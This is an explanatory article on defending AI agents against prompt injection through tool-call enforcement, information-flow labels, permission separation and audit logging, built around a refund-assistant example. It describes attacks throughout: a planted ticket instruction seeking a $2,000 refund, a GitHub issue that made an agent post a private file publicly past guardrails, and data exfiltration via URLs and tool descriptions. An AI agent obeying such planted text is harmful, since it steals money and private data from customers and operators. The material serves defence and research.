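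In the audit's demonstration with a simulated payment system, a scripted model output contained a tool call to redirect a merchant's income to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal path carried out the change. ScopeGate, an enforcement point built for the study, blocked the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

Developers often leave out these checks in their own tools as well. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. The scan read the code without running it, so it shows missing checks, not successful attacks.

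### A rule for the refund

A refund rule for ticket 512 needs the tool's name, the allowed values and a response for calls that fail:

```
allow issue_refund
  when order_id == "7731"
   and amount_usd > 0
   and amount_usd <= 84
otherwise return "Refund not allowed: check the order and amount."
```

Suppose the order service returns the price as 84.0 and the planner copies it correctly:

```json
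{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "7731", "amount_usd": 84 } }
```

The order number matches, 84 is more than zero, and 84 is no more than 84. All three conditions hold, so the enforcement point passes the call to the payment service.

Now suppose the planner drops the decimal point:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "7731", "amount_usd": 840 } }
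```

The order number still matches and the amount is positive, but $840 is more than $84. The enforcement point blocks the call, and the planner receives the message and can correct its mistake. The standing account would have paid $840, because its limit was $5,000. The rule would also block the attacker's $2,000 refund on order 4410, which fails on both the order number and the amount.

Small errors in such a rule can make it block valid calls or allow invalid ones. If the payment service counts in cents, 84 means 84 cents, and the rule blocks the correct refund of 8400. ScopeGate's early version had a subtler error involving NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that blocks amounts greater than 84 lets NaN through, while one that allows only amounts between 0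 and 84 stops it. This is a good reason to write rules that state what is allowed, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975.

ScopeGate also blocks any call that causes an error in the check, and it can require a trusted unique code on each payment so that a repeated request doesn't trigger a second payment. The refund rule lacks this protection, so it still relies on the payment service to count refunds, or on a rule that looks at earlier actions.

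In tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls designed to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 forbidden calls from a language model that read the reason for each refusal before trying again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in one test, but ten calls are too few to show how often it would block legitimate work.

### How Progent writes and changes the rules

Ordinary code can fill in the refund rule, but nobody can write the full rules for a request such as "do what Alice asks in her email" until the agent has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rules and fixed software controls how they change.

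A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's arguments meet set conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern in text. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. After a block it can stop the agent, ask the user or, by default, return a message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task.

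The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It hasn't seen the tool's result yet, so planted text there can't influence the decision. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

Progent then compares the two policies with a solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

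A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion, even if it tightens some rules while loosening one. Narrowings take effect automatically, and expansions need approval.

Suppose Progent ran the refund assistant and the first policy for ticket 512 allowed refunds on order 7731 up to $500:

| What happens | Proposed change | Solver's result | What follows |
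|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket contains the planted instruction | Also allow refunds up to $2,000 on order 4410 | Expansion | Waits for approval |
| The order service returns the price | Lower the cap on order 7731 to $84 | Narrowing | Takes effect |
| The customer asks for a replacement instead | Also allow `read_stock` | Expansion | Waits for approval |

For the first change, the solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. It finds one, a $2,000 refund on order 4410, so the change is an expansion. For the second, such a call would need an amount that is both no more than 84 and more than 500, which is impossible, so the change is a narrowing.

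The solver compares only the policies, so it treats the legitimate replacement request and the planted one alike, and the approver has to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that between approvals, the set of calls an agent can make can shrink but can't grow. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the first policy is right. If the model omits the cap on refunds from its first draft, the solver has nothing narrower to compare it with. An attacker could also exploit automatic narrowing by planting text that causes the model to remove a permission the task needs. The customer might then not get her $84, which is a failure, though a much less serious one than theft.

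### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent. They used GPT-4o as the agent and to write the policies. They also set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user.

| Test | Approval setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, no changes | 2.5% |
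| AgentDojo | Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB | No defence | 70.3% |
| ASB | Every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that would have needed approval, but this doesn't show how many approval prompts a user would see in a day.

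The two best-known results, 1.0% and 3.9%, are weak evidence about the solver, because automatic approval let every expansion through. They mostly measure how well a language model writes policies when the tasks are fairly clear. The solver would matter most when planted text manipulates the model that updates the policy, but only if the approver refuses the change.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubted that a person without prior knowledge of the tools could have told them apart either. When they wrote the rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, no attack succeeded.

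*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* takes the stricter position that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even when a developer prepares the policy in advance, because an injected instruction could corrupt the rule along with the call. The argument is strong where the operator can list the right values, as with the refund assistant. For open-ended requests, this position leaves an agent with either very broad rules or no useful permissions. Progent is a reasonable compromise for these requests, especially if a person reviews the first policy.

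Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't prevent false statements in the agent's replies. It also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as text on a product page that leads a shopping agent to prefer one seller.

### PACE and the check against the request

Inspecting tools once, before connecting them, can't always replace checking each call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose an email tool's code sends whatever text the model gives it. One version comes with instructions to use a fixed template, and another with instructions to copy a password into the message. Reviewers can't tell the two versions apart from the code, which is identical. The difference appears only when the agent is about to send something.

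PACE decides on each tool call immediately before it runs, when it can compare the exact call with the user's original request. It copies the call and runs two checks. One traces where the call's contents came from and looks for a path from secrets or untrusted text to a harmful action. The other works out the effects the call would have and checks them against permissions that fixed rules derive from the user's request. These permissions can cover the purpose, the resource, the arguments, a budget and an expiry time. Text from the model can't add to them.

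The researchers tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models, including gpt-5.6-luna, which is newer than the models in Progent's tests. Across 79 combinations of model and attack type, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded every time against gpt-5.6-luna with no defense and 8.1% of the time with PACE. This is some evidence that newer models still need the check.

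Li and colleagues also ran Progent on some of these benchmarks, where it did much worse than in its own paper. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in the descriptions of MCP tools, the most effective type of attack against gpt-5.6-luna succeeded 86.9% of the time with no defence, 46.4% with Progent and 2.7% with PACE. Progent also raised the agent's task refusal rate from 28.0% to 78.4%. One likely reason is that the model writing Progent's first policy reads the tool descriptions and treats them as trustworthy. These figures aren't directly comparable with Progent's 1.0%, because they are for the most effective type of attack and developers tend to set up their own system more carefully than its rivals.

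In the full tests, PACE lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by at most about three percentage points. In a closer study of 1,167 cases, the drop was sometimes much larger. On the AgentDyn benchmark, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. Most of the protection in that study came from checking effects against the request. Tracing paths without that check cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, because it stopped so many legitimate calls.

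Li and colleagues' proofs also apply only to a strict version of their system, which keeps every path cut. The version they tested can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's request authorises it, and it can apply certain prepared repairs without checking the call again. The tested version may still be the better one to use, but the evidence for its security comes from tests rather than proofs. An automated search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

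The useful part of PACE for the retailer is its check of each tool call against the request. The refund rule already does this on a small scale by requiring the call to be about order 7731, the order in the support worker's request.

### Delay and wrongly blocked calls

Simple checks take little time. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local machine, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. In Microsoft's own tests, checking a call against a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond. If the check runs on a distant server, the network will probably add more delay than the check does.

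Checks that consult another language model are slower and cost more, as AgenTRIM's doubled costs showed, so a sensible design uses them sparingly. Lin and colleagues run the cheap privilege check first, so no model evaluates a call the agent has no permission to make. Fixed rules then approve calls with low risk scores and block those with high ones, and only the calls in between go to a model.

Wrongly blocked calls are a more serious problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 legitimate calls, or 1.2%. All six were database searches that used "or", which resembles a common attack. A ticket takes several calls, and if each of four calls had a 1.2% chance of a wrong block, about 4.7% of tickets would have at least one. Yuan and colleagues suggest making exceptions for particular tools. They also acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss new kinds of attack,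 so blocking all 48 known attacks doesn't predict how well Aegis would perform against an attacker who invents new ones.

*Parallax* (2026) shows that stricter settings can block legitimate calls as well as attacks. The system's default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. Its strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate calls. Few businesses would accept that, and staff would look for ways to turn the check off.

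*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that many wrongly blocked tool calls only look something up. The study sorted the 69 tools in AgentDojo by hand and let 44 of them run without a check because they only read the user's own data. The reasoning is that a planted instruction to read something does no harm until the agent sends or changes something, and the system still checks those calls. The study also kept checking the tool that opens web pages, because a web address can carry stolen data out, a gap that AgenTRIM's labels had left open.

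That reasoning doesn't carry over to `read_order`, which exposes other people's data, so the retailer should check the order number on every read.

A block can also push an agent towards a worse choice. ToolPrivBench showed that agents turn to stronger tools after temporary errors, and an agent may do the same after a refusal. The refusal message should therefore state that the action isn't allowed, so that the agent doesn't treat the refusal as a fault to work around. The stronger tool needs a rule too. If the retailer limits `issue_refund` to $84 but leaves `manage_orders` unchecked, a blocked planner may use `manage_orders` instead.

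### When to ask a person

When the rules don't settle whether to allow a call, a person has to decide. Progent's results suggest that this can work, since no AgentDojo attack succeeded when a person reviewed every expansion. But a support worker with a hundred tickets to close may not read as carefully as someone taking part in a security test, and Zhu and colleagues' simulation of MiniScope showed that approval prompts can accumulate quickly.

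The retailer can keep prompts rare by asking a person only when approval and refusal are both plausible. The software should block the $840 refund without asking, because it is more than the customer paid. The $84 refund doesn't need a person's approval either. A refund of $84 plus $12 for return postage might need it, because the retailer sometimes pays for postage and the order database doesn't show whether it should this time.

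The reviewer needs facts from outside the agent, because a message from the model such as "The customer is entitled to this refund" may repeat a claim planted by an attacker. The approval screen should show the exact order and amount in the call, next to the price and delivery status from the retailer's database. If nobody answers in time, the enforcement point should refuse the call. Otherwise an attacker could send a request when no reviewer is working and wait for it to be approved by default.

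One approval should also allow only one action. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a step, changes its plan or restarts after a crash can carry out a single approved action several times. Single-use tokens don't prevent this if the agent gets a fresh token for each attempt. In the refund case, one click could send the customer $84 three times. To prevent this, the server that issues the tokens has to count how often the agent has used each approval and keep that count in storage that a restart doesn't erase.

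## Preventing harmful combinations of permitted actions

An enforcement point that checks each call separately can allow every step of a data leak. Suppose the refund assistant still has its standing account, and the message in ticket 512 ends with a request to send the details of order 4410 to an address the attacker controls. The assistant is allowed to read any order and to send email, so both calls pass, and the attacker receives another customer's name and address.

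Narrower permissions reduce what an agent can leak, but many useful tasks require both reading and sending. Whether an email does harm often depends on what the agent read before writing it, and a check on the email call alone doesn't include that history.

### A leak from a private GitHub repository

*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes a demonstration of this problem by Noma Labs, the research team of a security company. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Its Agentic Workflows feature runs an AI agent when something happens in a repository, such as someone assigning an issue (a posted question or bug report).

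The workflow in the demonstration read each assigned issue and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting, but its text contained instructions for the agent. The agent then fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. An outsider could have done the same without having a password or writing code.

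GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, and the researchers got past them. No company lost data, because they attacked their own test repositories, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The attack also required a workflow that could read other repositories, and GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the workflow's owner must configure that access and supply a token for it. But an agent that answers questions about one project may well need to read a related one, so the setting is easy to justify when a team reviews it in isolation.

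InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) summarises Noma's recommendations, which include limiting the agent's permissions to what it strictly needs and restricting what it can disclose in public. Either would have helped here, because the agent needed both access to the private repository and the ability to comment publicly to leak the data.

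### Willison's three properties and Meta's "Rule of Two"

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, had already turned this observation into a rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

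The GitHub workflow had all three. Willison advises people who connect ready-made tools to avoid the combination entirely, because nobody has a fully reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions. Detection products often advertise that they catch around 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

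Outside communication is hard to remove because an agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address, and a link that the user clicks can carry data the same way. A single tool can also supply all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and publish proposed code changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* proposed a similar rule in October 2025. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Two of the properties, processing untrustworthy input and reaching sensitive systems or private data, closely match Willison's. The third is broader than his, covering any change of state as well as outside communication. An agent that needs all three should work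 under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The broader third property matters for the refund assistant because paying a refund changes state without sending anyone private data. Willison's rule is about data theft, so it wouldn't cover the $2,000 refund on order 4410. Meta's rule covers it, since the payment service is a sensitive system and the customer's message is untrusted.

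Meta's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is an overstatement. An agent with no private data that reads strangers' text and edits a public help page could still replace the page with nonsense. The rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences, and it works best as a quick test of a design. The refund assistant fails the test because it reads customers' messages, accesses their orders, and sends payments and emails. Having a worker approve every action would satisfy the rule but remove most of the reason for having an assistant. The retailer has three other remedies, and each has a drawback.

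### Separating the permissions

One remedy is to divide the work so that no component has the full combination. The retailer could give the customer's message to a reading component that has no tools and can return only a short form:

```json
{ "request": "refund", "reason": "damaged_item" }
```

The planner works from this form and never receives the message itself. Ordinary code rejects any value that isn't on a fixed list, so the form can't carry a planted sentence about order 4410. The attacker can still make the reader choose the wrong reason, but that gives them much less control than choosing the order or the recipient would.

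Limiting requests to fixed options loses detail. If a customer writes that her kettle's lid is cracked and a new lid would be enough, her request fits neither "refund" nor "replacement". Someone has to handle her ticket by hand or keep adding options to the form. If the retailer adds a free-text field to save time, the planted sentence can pass through again.

GitHub also separates components. Its *Under the hood* (2026) describes workflows built on isolation, constrained outputs and logging, and Expert Insights reports that separate jobs make privileged changes, so the agent has less direct access to secrets. This protects write credentials, but a private file can still leak if the agent is allowed to read it and the separate job is allowed to publish the agent's text. Preventing that leak requires separating private data from the outside world, or untrusted text from everything else.

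### Forbidding sequences within a session

If one agent has to keep all its permissions, software can restrict the order or combination in which the agent uses them. Muruaga does this with X, the list of forbidden combinations in each agent's scope. The organisation first sorts its tools into types of action, such as reading, writing and sending outside. For each outcome it wants to prevent, it then lists types of action that the outcome can't happen without. During a session, the gateway keeps the set H of types the agent has already used. It allows a new action of type t only if

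{h, t} ∉ X for every h in H

Muruaga proves that this prevents every listed outcome. Any leak must use both types in some forbidden pair. When the agent attempts the second, the first is already in H, so the gateway refuses the attempt.

The proof holds only if the list covers every unwanted outcome and stays fixed during the session. The gateway must also decide on one action at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent could ask to read while another asks to send, and the gateway could approve both before either action was in H.

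Forbidding pairs of actions doesn't prevent every harmful combination. An agent could read a confidential document, copy it into a shared file and then send an internal message without any two of those steps being a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore adds longer ordered sequences. The lists can be short, with three to seven pairs and two to eight longer sequences in each of AgentDojo's four domains, but a single omission can let many attacks through. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, and removing one pair let 39.9% of them succeed.

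### The *Bounded Agents* results

For the main security test, Muruaga used 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the attack didn't depend on a planted instruction fooling the model. The results therefore mainly measure the enforcement, not the model's judgement. Without the defence, between 75% and 100% of data leaks succeeded, depending on the domain and the type of leak. With it, none did. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records, such as calendars. These partial reductions came mostly from a separate check that compares each action with the task the user declared.

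Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task: twelve added a calendar event, and two changed a scheduled payment. The software classed the attacker's action and the legitimate one as the same kind of writing, so it couldn't refuse one and allow the other. In the remaining four, the attacker deleted a file after the agent had read something, a combination that wasn't on Muruaga's list. Adding it would block these four attacks, but it would also block users who want an agent to read old files and delete them. The other 14 are harder to fix, because splitting actions into ever finer types eventually amounts to checking the arguments of each call.

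A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured how often the agent still finished the user's task across 949 combinations. In the strict setting, the software refused every action that needed a person's approval, while in the interactive setting it simulated a person who approved them.

| Domain | No defence | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
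| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. These drops reflect the whole system, including the approval and task checks, so forbidding sequences of actions would probably reduce completion less on its own. Completion barely fell for travel tasks, but it fell by ten points for banking tasks even in the interactive setting.

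Muruaga designed the system, wrote the lists for each domain, corrected configuration faults before the final runs and ran the tests. Someone else applying the design to unfamiliar tools would probably get worse results. Muruaga also devised 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the defence, and 23 failed. The other reads the data in one session and sends it in another, which works because H starts empty in each session. This attack is practical if the assistant's memory lasts between sessions.

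Progent, which checks individual calls against written rules, also allowed no successful attacks when Muruaga ran it on AgentDojo with handwritten policies, and it completed slightly more tasks. Good rules on individual calls may therefore be enough when somebody can state the right arguments in advance, so sequence rules help most in tasks where nobody can.

### The refund confirmation

Banning `send_email` in any session that has used `read_order` would stop the theft of order 4410's details, but it would also stop the assistant from telling the customer that her $84 is on its way, because it has to read order 7731 before it can pay. Sending the email first wouldn't help, because Muruaga's pairs apply in either sequence, so an early "we're looking into it" would block the later read.

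Muruaga's design has an exception for such cases. If the task, as declared before the session starts, explicitly needs both types of action, the pair comes off the list. For the refund assistant this lifts the ban completely, since every ticket needs both, and the attacker's email becomes possible again. The rule has to distinguish between recipients:

```
deny send_email
  when this session has read an order
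   and the recipient is not the customer of that order
```

Like the refund cap, the customer's address has to come from the retailer's database and not from the ticket's text.

| Rule | Refund confirmation to the customer | Order 4410's details to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Check each call separately | Sent | Sent |
| Never read an order and send an email | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same ban, lifted when the task needs both | Sent | Sent |
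| After reading an order, email only its customer | Sent | Blocked |

The grant for ticket 512 already fixes the recipient in this way, so the retailer wouldn't need the sequence rule while that grant is in force. It would need the rule for a general support assistant that reads several orders and writes to couriers and suppliers as well as customers. Fixing the recipient also isn't enough when the assistant handles two tickets in one session, because it could send the right customer an email that contains another customer's address. To catch that, the software has to track the data as well as the actions.

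### Labelling data so that rules follow it

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as software uses it. A confidentiality label specifies who may receive the data, and an integrity label indicates whether the source is trusted. Anything an agent produces from labelled data inherits the labels.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system outside the model that blocks harmful combinations of permitted actions. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to whatever could have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a document from a supplier, then an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE traces the email back to the untrusted supplier document and the sensitive internal file, so it blocks the email. If the agent had read only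 public documents, FORGE would allow the same email.

Every ticket the refund assistant handles contains a customer's message, so untrusted input is always present. A more useful rule could check whose data the email could contain, by requiring the recipient to be the customer of every order in the email's history. This blocks an email sent after the assistant has read two customers' orders, even if the email would have mentioned only one. FORGE can't see which text the model used, so it assumes that everything in the conversation influenced what came next. The retailer can avoid most of these wrongly blocked emails by starting a new session for each ticket.

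Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies inside FORGE. The first, from an earlier information-flow design called FIDES, forbids consequential actions once the conversation contains untrusted text. The second, their own provenance policy, allows an action even after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as the user asked for its effect and its target comes from an acceptable source. On ticket 512, the FIDES policy would refuse the $84 refund once the customer's message entered the conversation. The provenance policy could allow it if the support worker had asked for a refund and the order number came from the retailer's own records.

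They ran both five times on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. Every configuration below also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools from the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
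| FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks under the provenance policy as under FIDES's policy, with nearly the same protection. Its completion rate was still 21 points lower than with the repeated request alone, so it failed more than one in five of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise finish. Picking the tools in advance lowered the completion rate by about ten points. Some organisations might prefer that trade-off for low-risk work, although a 3.1% attack success rate is high when an attacker can keep trying.

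The comparison may favour the provenance policy, because the same researchers wrote it and built the system that ran both policies. The original FIDES design can also hide tool results from the model and reveal them selectively, so the result for its policy running inside FORGE may understate what the whole design can do. The agent was a 2024 model, and newer models might recover better from a refusal.

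The same system improved results in customer service. Palumbo and colleagues turned the written rules of an airline and a shop into FORGE policies and tested three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several shop rules depended on earlier steps, such as which payment method a customer originally used for an order. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. A task generally failed if the agent broke the company's rules, and a refusal gave the agent a chance to correct itself. Many of the retailer's refund rules also depend on earlier steps, so the losses on AgentDojo may overstate how much labelled data would reduce the retailer's task success.

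### CaMeL and designs that fix the plan first

CaMeL, another earlier design, also follows data, but it requires a different kind of agent, one that makes a plan from the user's request before it handles outside data. Later data can fill in values but can't add steps. Each value carries a capability that limits where it can go. In the refund case, a plan made from the worker's request would have no step for order 4410, and the ticket's text couldn't add one.

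Willison called CaMeL a promising new direction in April 2025, and researchers still use it as a reference point. Palumbo and colleagues group it with FIDES and IsolateGPT as designs that limit prompt injection through the agent's structure. IsolateGPT, for example, sends information between services through a central hub. FORGE and *Bounded Agents* instead put a check around an existing agent, which is easier for a company that bought its agent from someone else. Neither set of AgentDojo tests included CaMeL, so the figures above can't show whether it would lose more or fewer tasks.

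Like the rules that Progent writes before the agent reads anything, CaMeL's plan can't cover a task that depends on an unread email, and letting the email's contents determine the plan would remove the protection. CaMeL also can't switch from a refund to a replacement in response to a customer's message unless the original plan included that choice. It therefore seems best suited to routine jobs whose steps a developer or user can state beforehand. Willison noted that research designs for application developers don't help people who assemble their own mixture of tools.

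### Permissions spread over several agents

Dividing permissions among agents helps only if one agent can't supply what another lacks. Suppose the retailer adds two more agents. A summary agent reads tickets and orders and writes notes on each customer, but it can't send anything outside. A newsletter agent reads those notes to decide whom to write to, and it can email anyone, but it never reads a customer's message. By Willison's test, each agent lacks one dangerous property. But a sentence planted in a ticket can still make the summary agent write private details and an instruction into a note, and the newsletter agent may follow that instruction the next morning. The sequence rule doesn't catch this either, because the two agents work in separate sessions.

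*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes looking for such paths before deployment. Least privilege limits what one identity can reach, and Parisel would also limit what it can reach through other agents it can influence. An agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats direct communication as working both ways, because a sub-agent's answer can carry planted text back to the agent that asked.

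To avoid flagging every trivial connection, the method scores how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth, in the organisation's structure, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, two sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department have D = 2 and F = 1.75, so the distance between them is about 0.055. For resources in finance and engineering, the smallest shared unit is one level higher, so D = 1 and the distance is about 0.219. The company sets its threshold at 0.219, so links between the two departments count, but links within finance don't.

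The retailer's notes belong to customer service and its mailing list to marketing. These departments have only the whole company in common, so D is 0. With the same F, the distance is 0.875, well above that threshold. The method therefore draws an arrow from the summary agent to the newsletter agent and counts it as a violation unless the retailer has explicitly permitted that influence. Even a permitted arrow fails a further test if the retailer requires order records and outside email to stay separate.

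Parisel also looks for agents that hold approval powers. An agent that can't read payroll may still be able to approve another agent's request to read it. The method flags an approving agent and a requesting agent if either can influence the other. For example, a refund agent could influence an approval agent by writing the evidence that the approval agent relies on.

For 50 agents with 200 permissions each, the calculation compares at most 50 × 49 × 200², or 98 million, pairs of permissions, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Interpreting the result takes more work. An arrow means that influence is possible, even if no data has moved along it. If all the retailer's agents write to one ticket system, the method could connect most of them, and the retailer would have to raise the threshold or approve a long list of arrows. Parisel illustrates the method only with the invented company,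 so nobody yet knows how many of its warnings would be worth acting on.

### Why limits on totals remain weak

Some harm comes from repeating one permitted action many times. An attacker who opens 300 customer accounts and gets a false $80 refund on each takes $24,000, even though each refund can match its own ticket, order and price. Rules about which actions can be combined would not stop this. The retailer needs to limit totals, such as the amount refunded per day or the number of orders read per hour.

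Surapani and colleagues name such limits, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents, along with enforcement at run time. Part of the difficulty is that tokens and grants describe one task, while a total has to be counted across many tasks, agents and services. Muruaga's budgets carry over from a parent agent to its children but cover only one session. Tracking combinations across sessions would need lasting records, which the design doesn't have.

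A retailer can prevent many harmful combinations of refunds by having the payment service track the total, since every refund passes through it. Information is harder to limit because it can leave through many services and has no agreed unit of measurement. Reading one delivery address is routine, but an agent could compile a customer list by reading 10,000 of them over a month, through four tools, for requests that each look reasonable.

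The size of the daily refund limit is also a compromise. A limit based on normal sales would stop legitimate payments after a product recall, while one high enough for a recall would let the attacker take $24,000 on an ordinary day. If all refunds stop at the limit, someone could use up the day's allowance with small claims and leave real customers unpaid. The retailer would do better to send refunds above the usual total to a person and stop them entirely only at a much higher figure. It can also set separate limits for new accounts, which the attacker with 300 of them would reach much sooner than regular customers.

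## Recording actions so they can be traced to a person

A daily limit on refunds may expose the attacker with 300 accounts only after some of the money has gone. The retailer must then work out which payments were fraudulent, what the assistant had read before each one, and which support worker handed over each ticket. An accountant may ask similar questions about an honest payment, such as the $84 on order 7731. Even if every access limit works perfectly, nobody may be able to answer these questions.

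### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues divide an audit into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the record can be trusted. The last depends on how the organisation protects its records, which the next section covers. For the other four, they propose one measure of whether the evidence exists and one of how good it is.

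| Question | Does the evidence exist? | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Average share of the needed fields kept for each recorded action |
| In what context? | Share of the job's phases that the record reveals | Number of steps, or length of time, in the missing phases |
| Did it break a rule? | Share of the rules that the record can settle | Time from a violation until the record would reveal it |
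| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the job | Average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |

Suppose the planner submits a request to refund $840 on ticket 512, which is blocked, and then submits a correct one. The job has five relevant actions: reading the ticket, reading the order, attempting the blocked refund, making the correct refund and sending the email. If the mail service keeps no log, the record covers four of the five actions, or 80%. If the payment log keeps only the time and the tool's name, but an auditor also needs the order, the amount and the result, the entry has two of the five necessary fields, or 40%. A system can therefore log every action and still not record enough for an auditor to reconstruct any of them.

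A phase is a run of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as waiting for approval or retrying. Two records can each miss one phase in ten, although one has lost a single step and the other a thousand, so the size of the gap matters too. The sub-agent's read of order 7731 has a chain of responsibility with three principals: the sub-agent, the planner and support worker 27. A log that lists only the two agents includes two of the three, but the chain is incomplete because it leaves out the person.

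Nian and colleagues have proposed these measures but have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, and they offer no guidance on what scores are good enough. Most of the measures compare the record with what happened, which an auditor usually doesn't know. The retailer could calculate these measures by running test tickets whose steps it has planned in advance.

### How one missing field can make rules uncheckable

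Some rules are simple enough for software to check against a record, such as "this tool needs a person's approval first". The check can find that the assistant complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide, however many entries the record has.

A rule π needs a set of fields F(π), and the record preserves a set of fields R about the steps that bear on the rule. Software can decide the rule only if F(π) ⊆ R, so it cannot do so if even one needed field is missing.

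| The retailer's rule | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| A refund never exceeds the price paid | Order, amount, price paid |
| Each grant pays out at most once | Grant, outcome |
| A person approves any refund of postage before it goes out | Postage amount, approver, times of approval and refund |
| Under one grant, the assistant emails only the customer whose order it read | Grant, order, recipient |

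If the logs don't identify the grant, the rules about single payments and email recipients can't be checked, and the share of rules that can be checked from the logs falls to 50%. Logging ten times as many refunds in the same format would not raise that share.

This result follows almost directly from what it means for a rule to need a field, and Nian and colleagues don't present it as a deep one. It is also slightly too strong for real rules. A $9,000 refund clearly breaks the price rule in a shop whose most expensive item costs $600, even if nobody recorded the price paid. But few violations are that obvious, so the retailer should write its rules first and use them to decide which fields to record.

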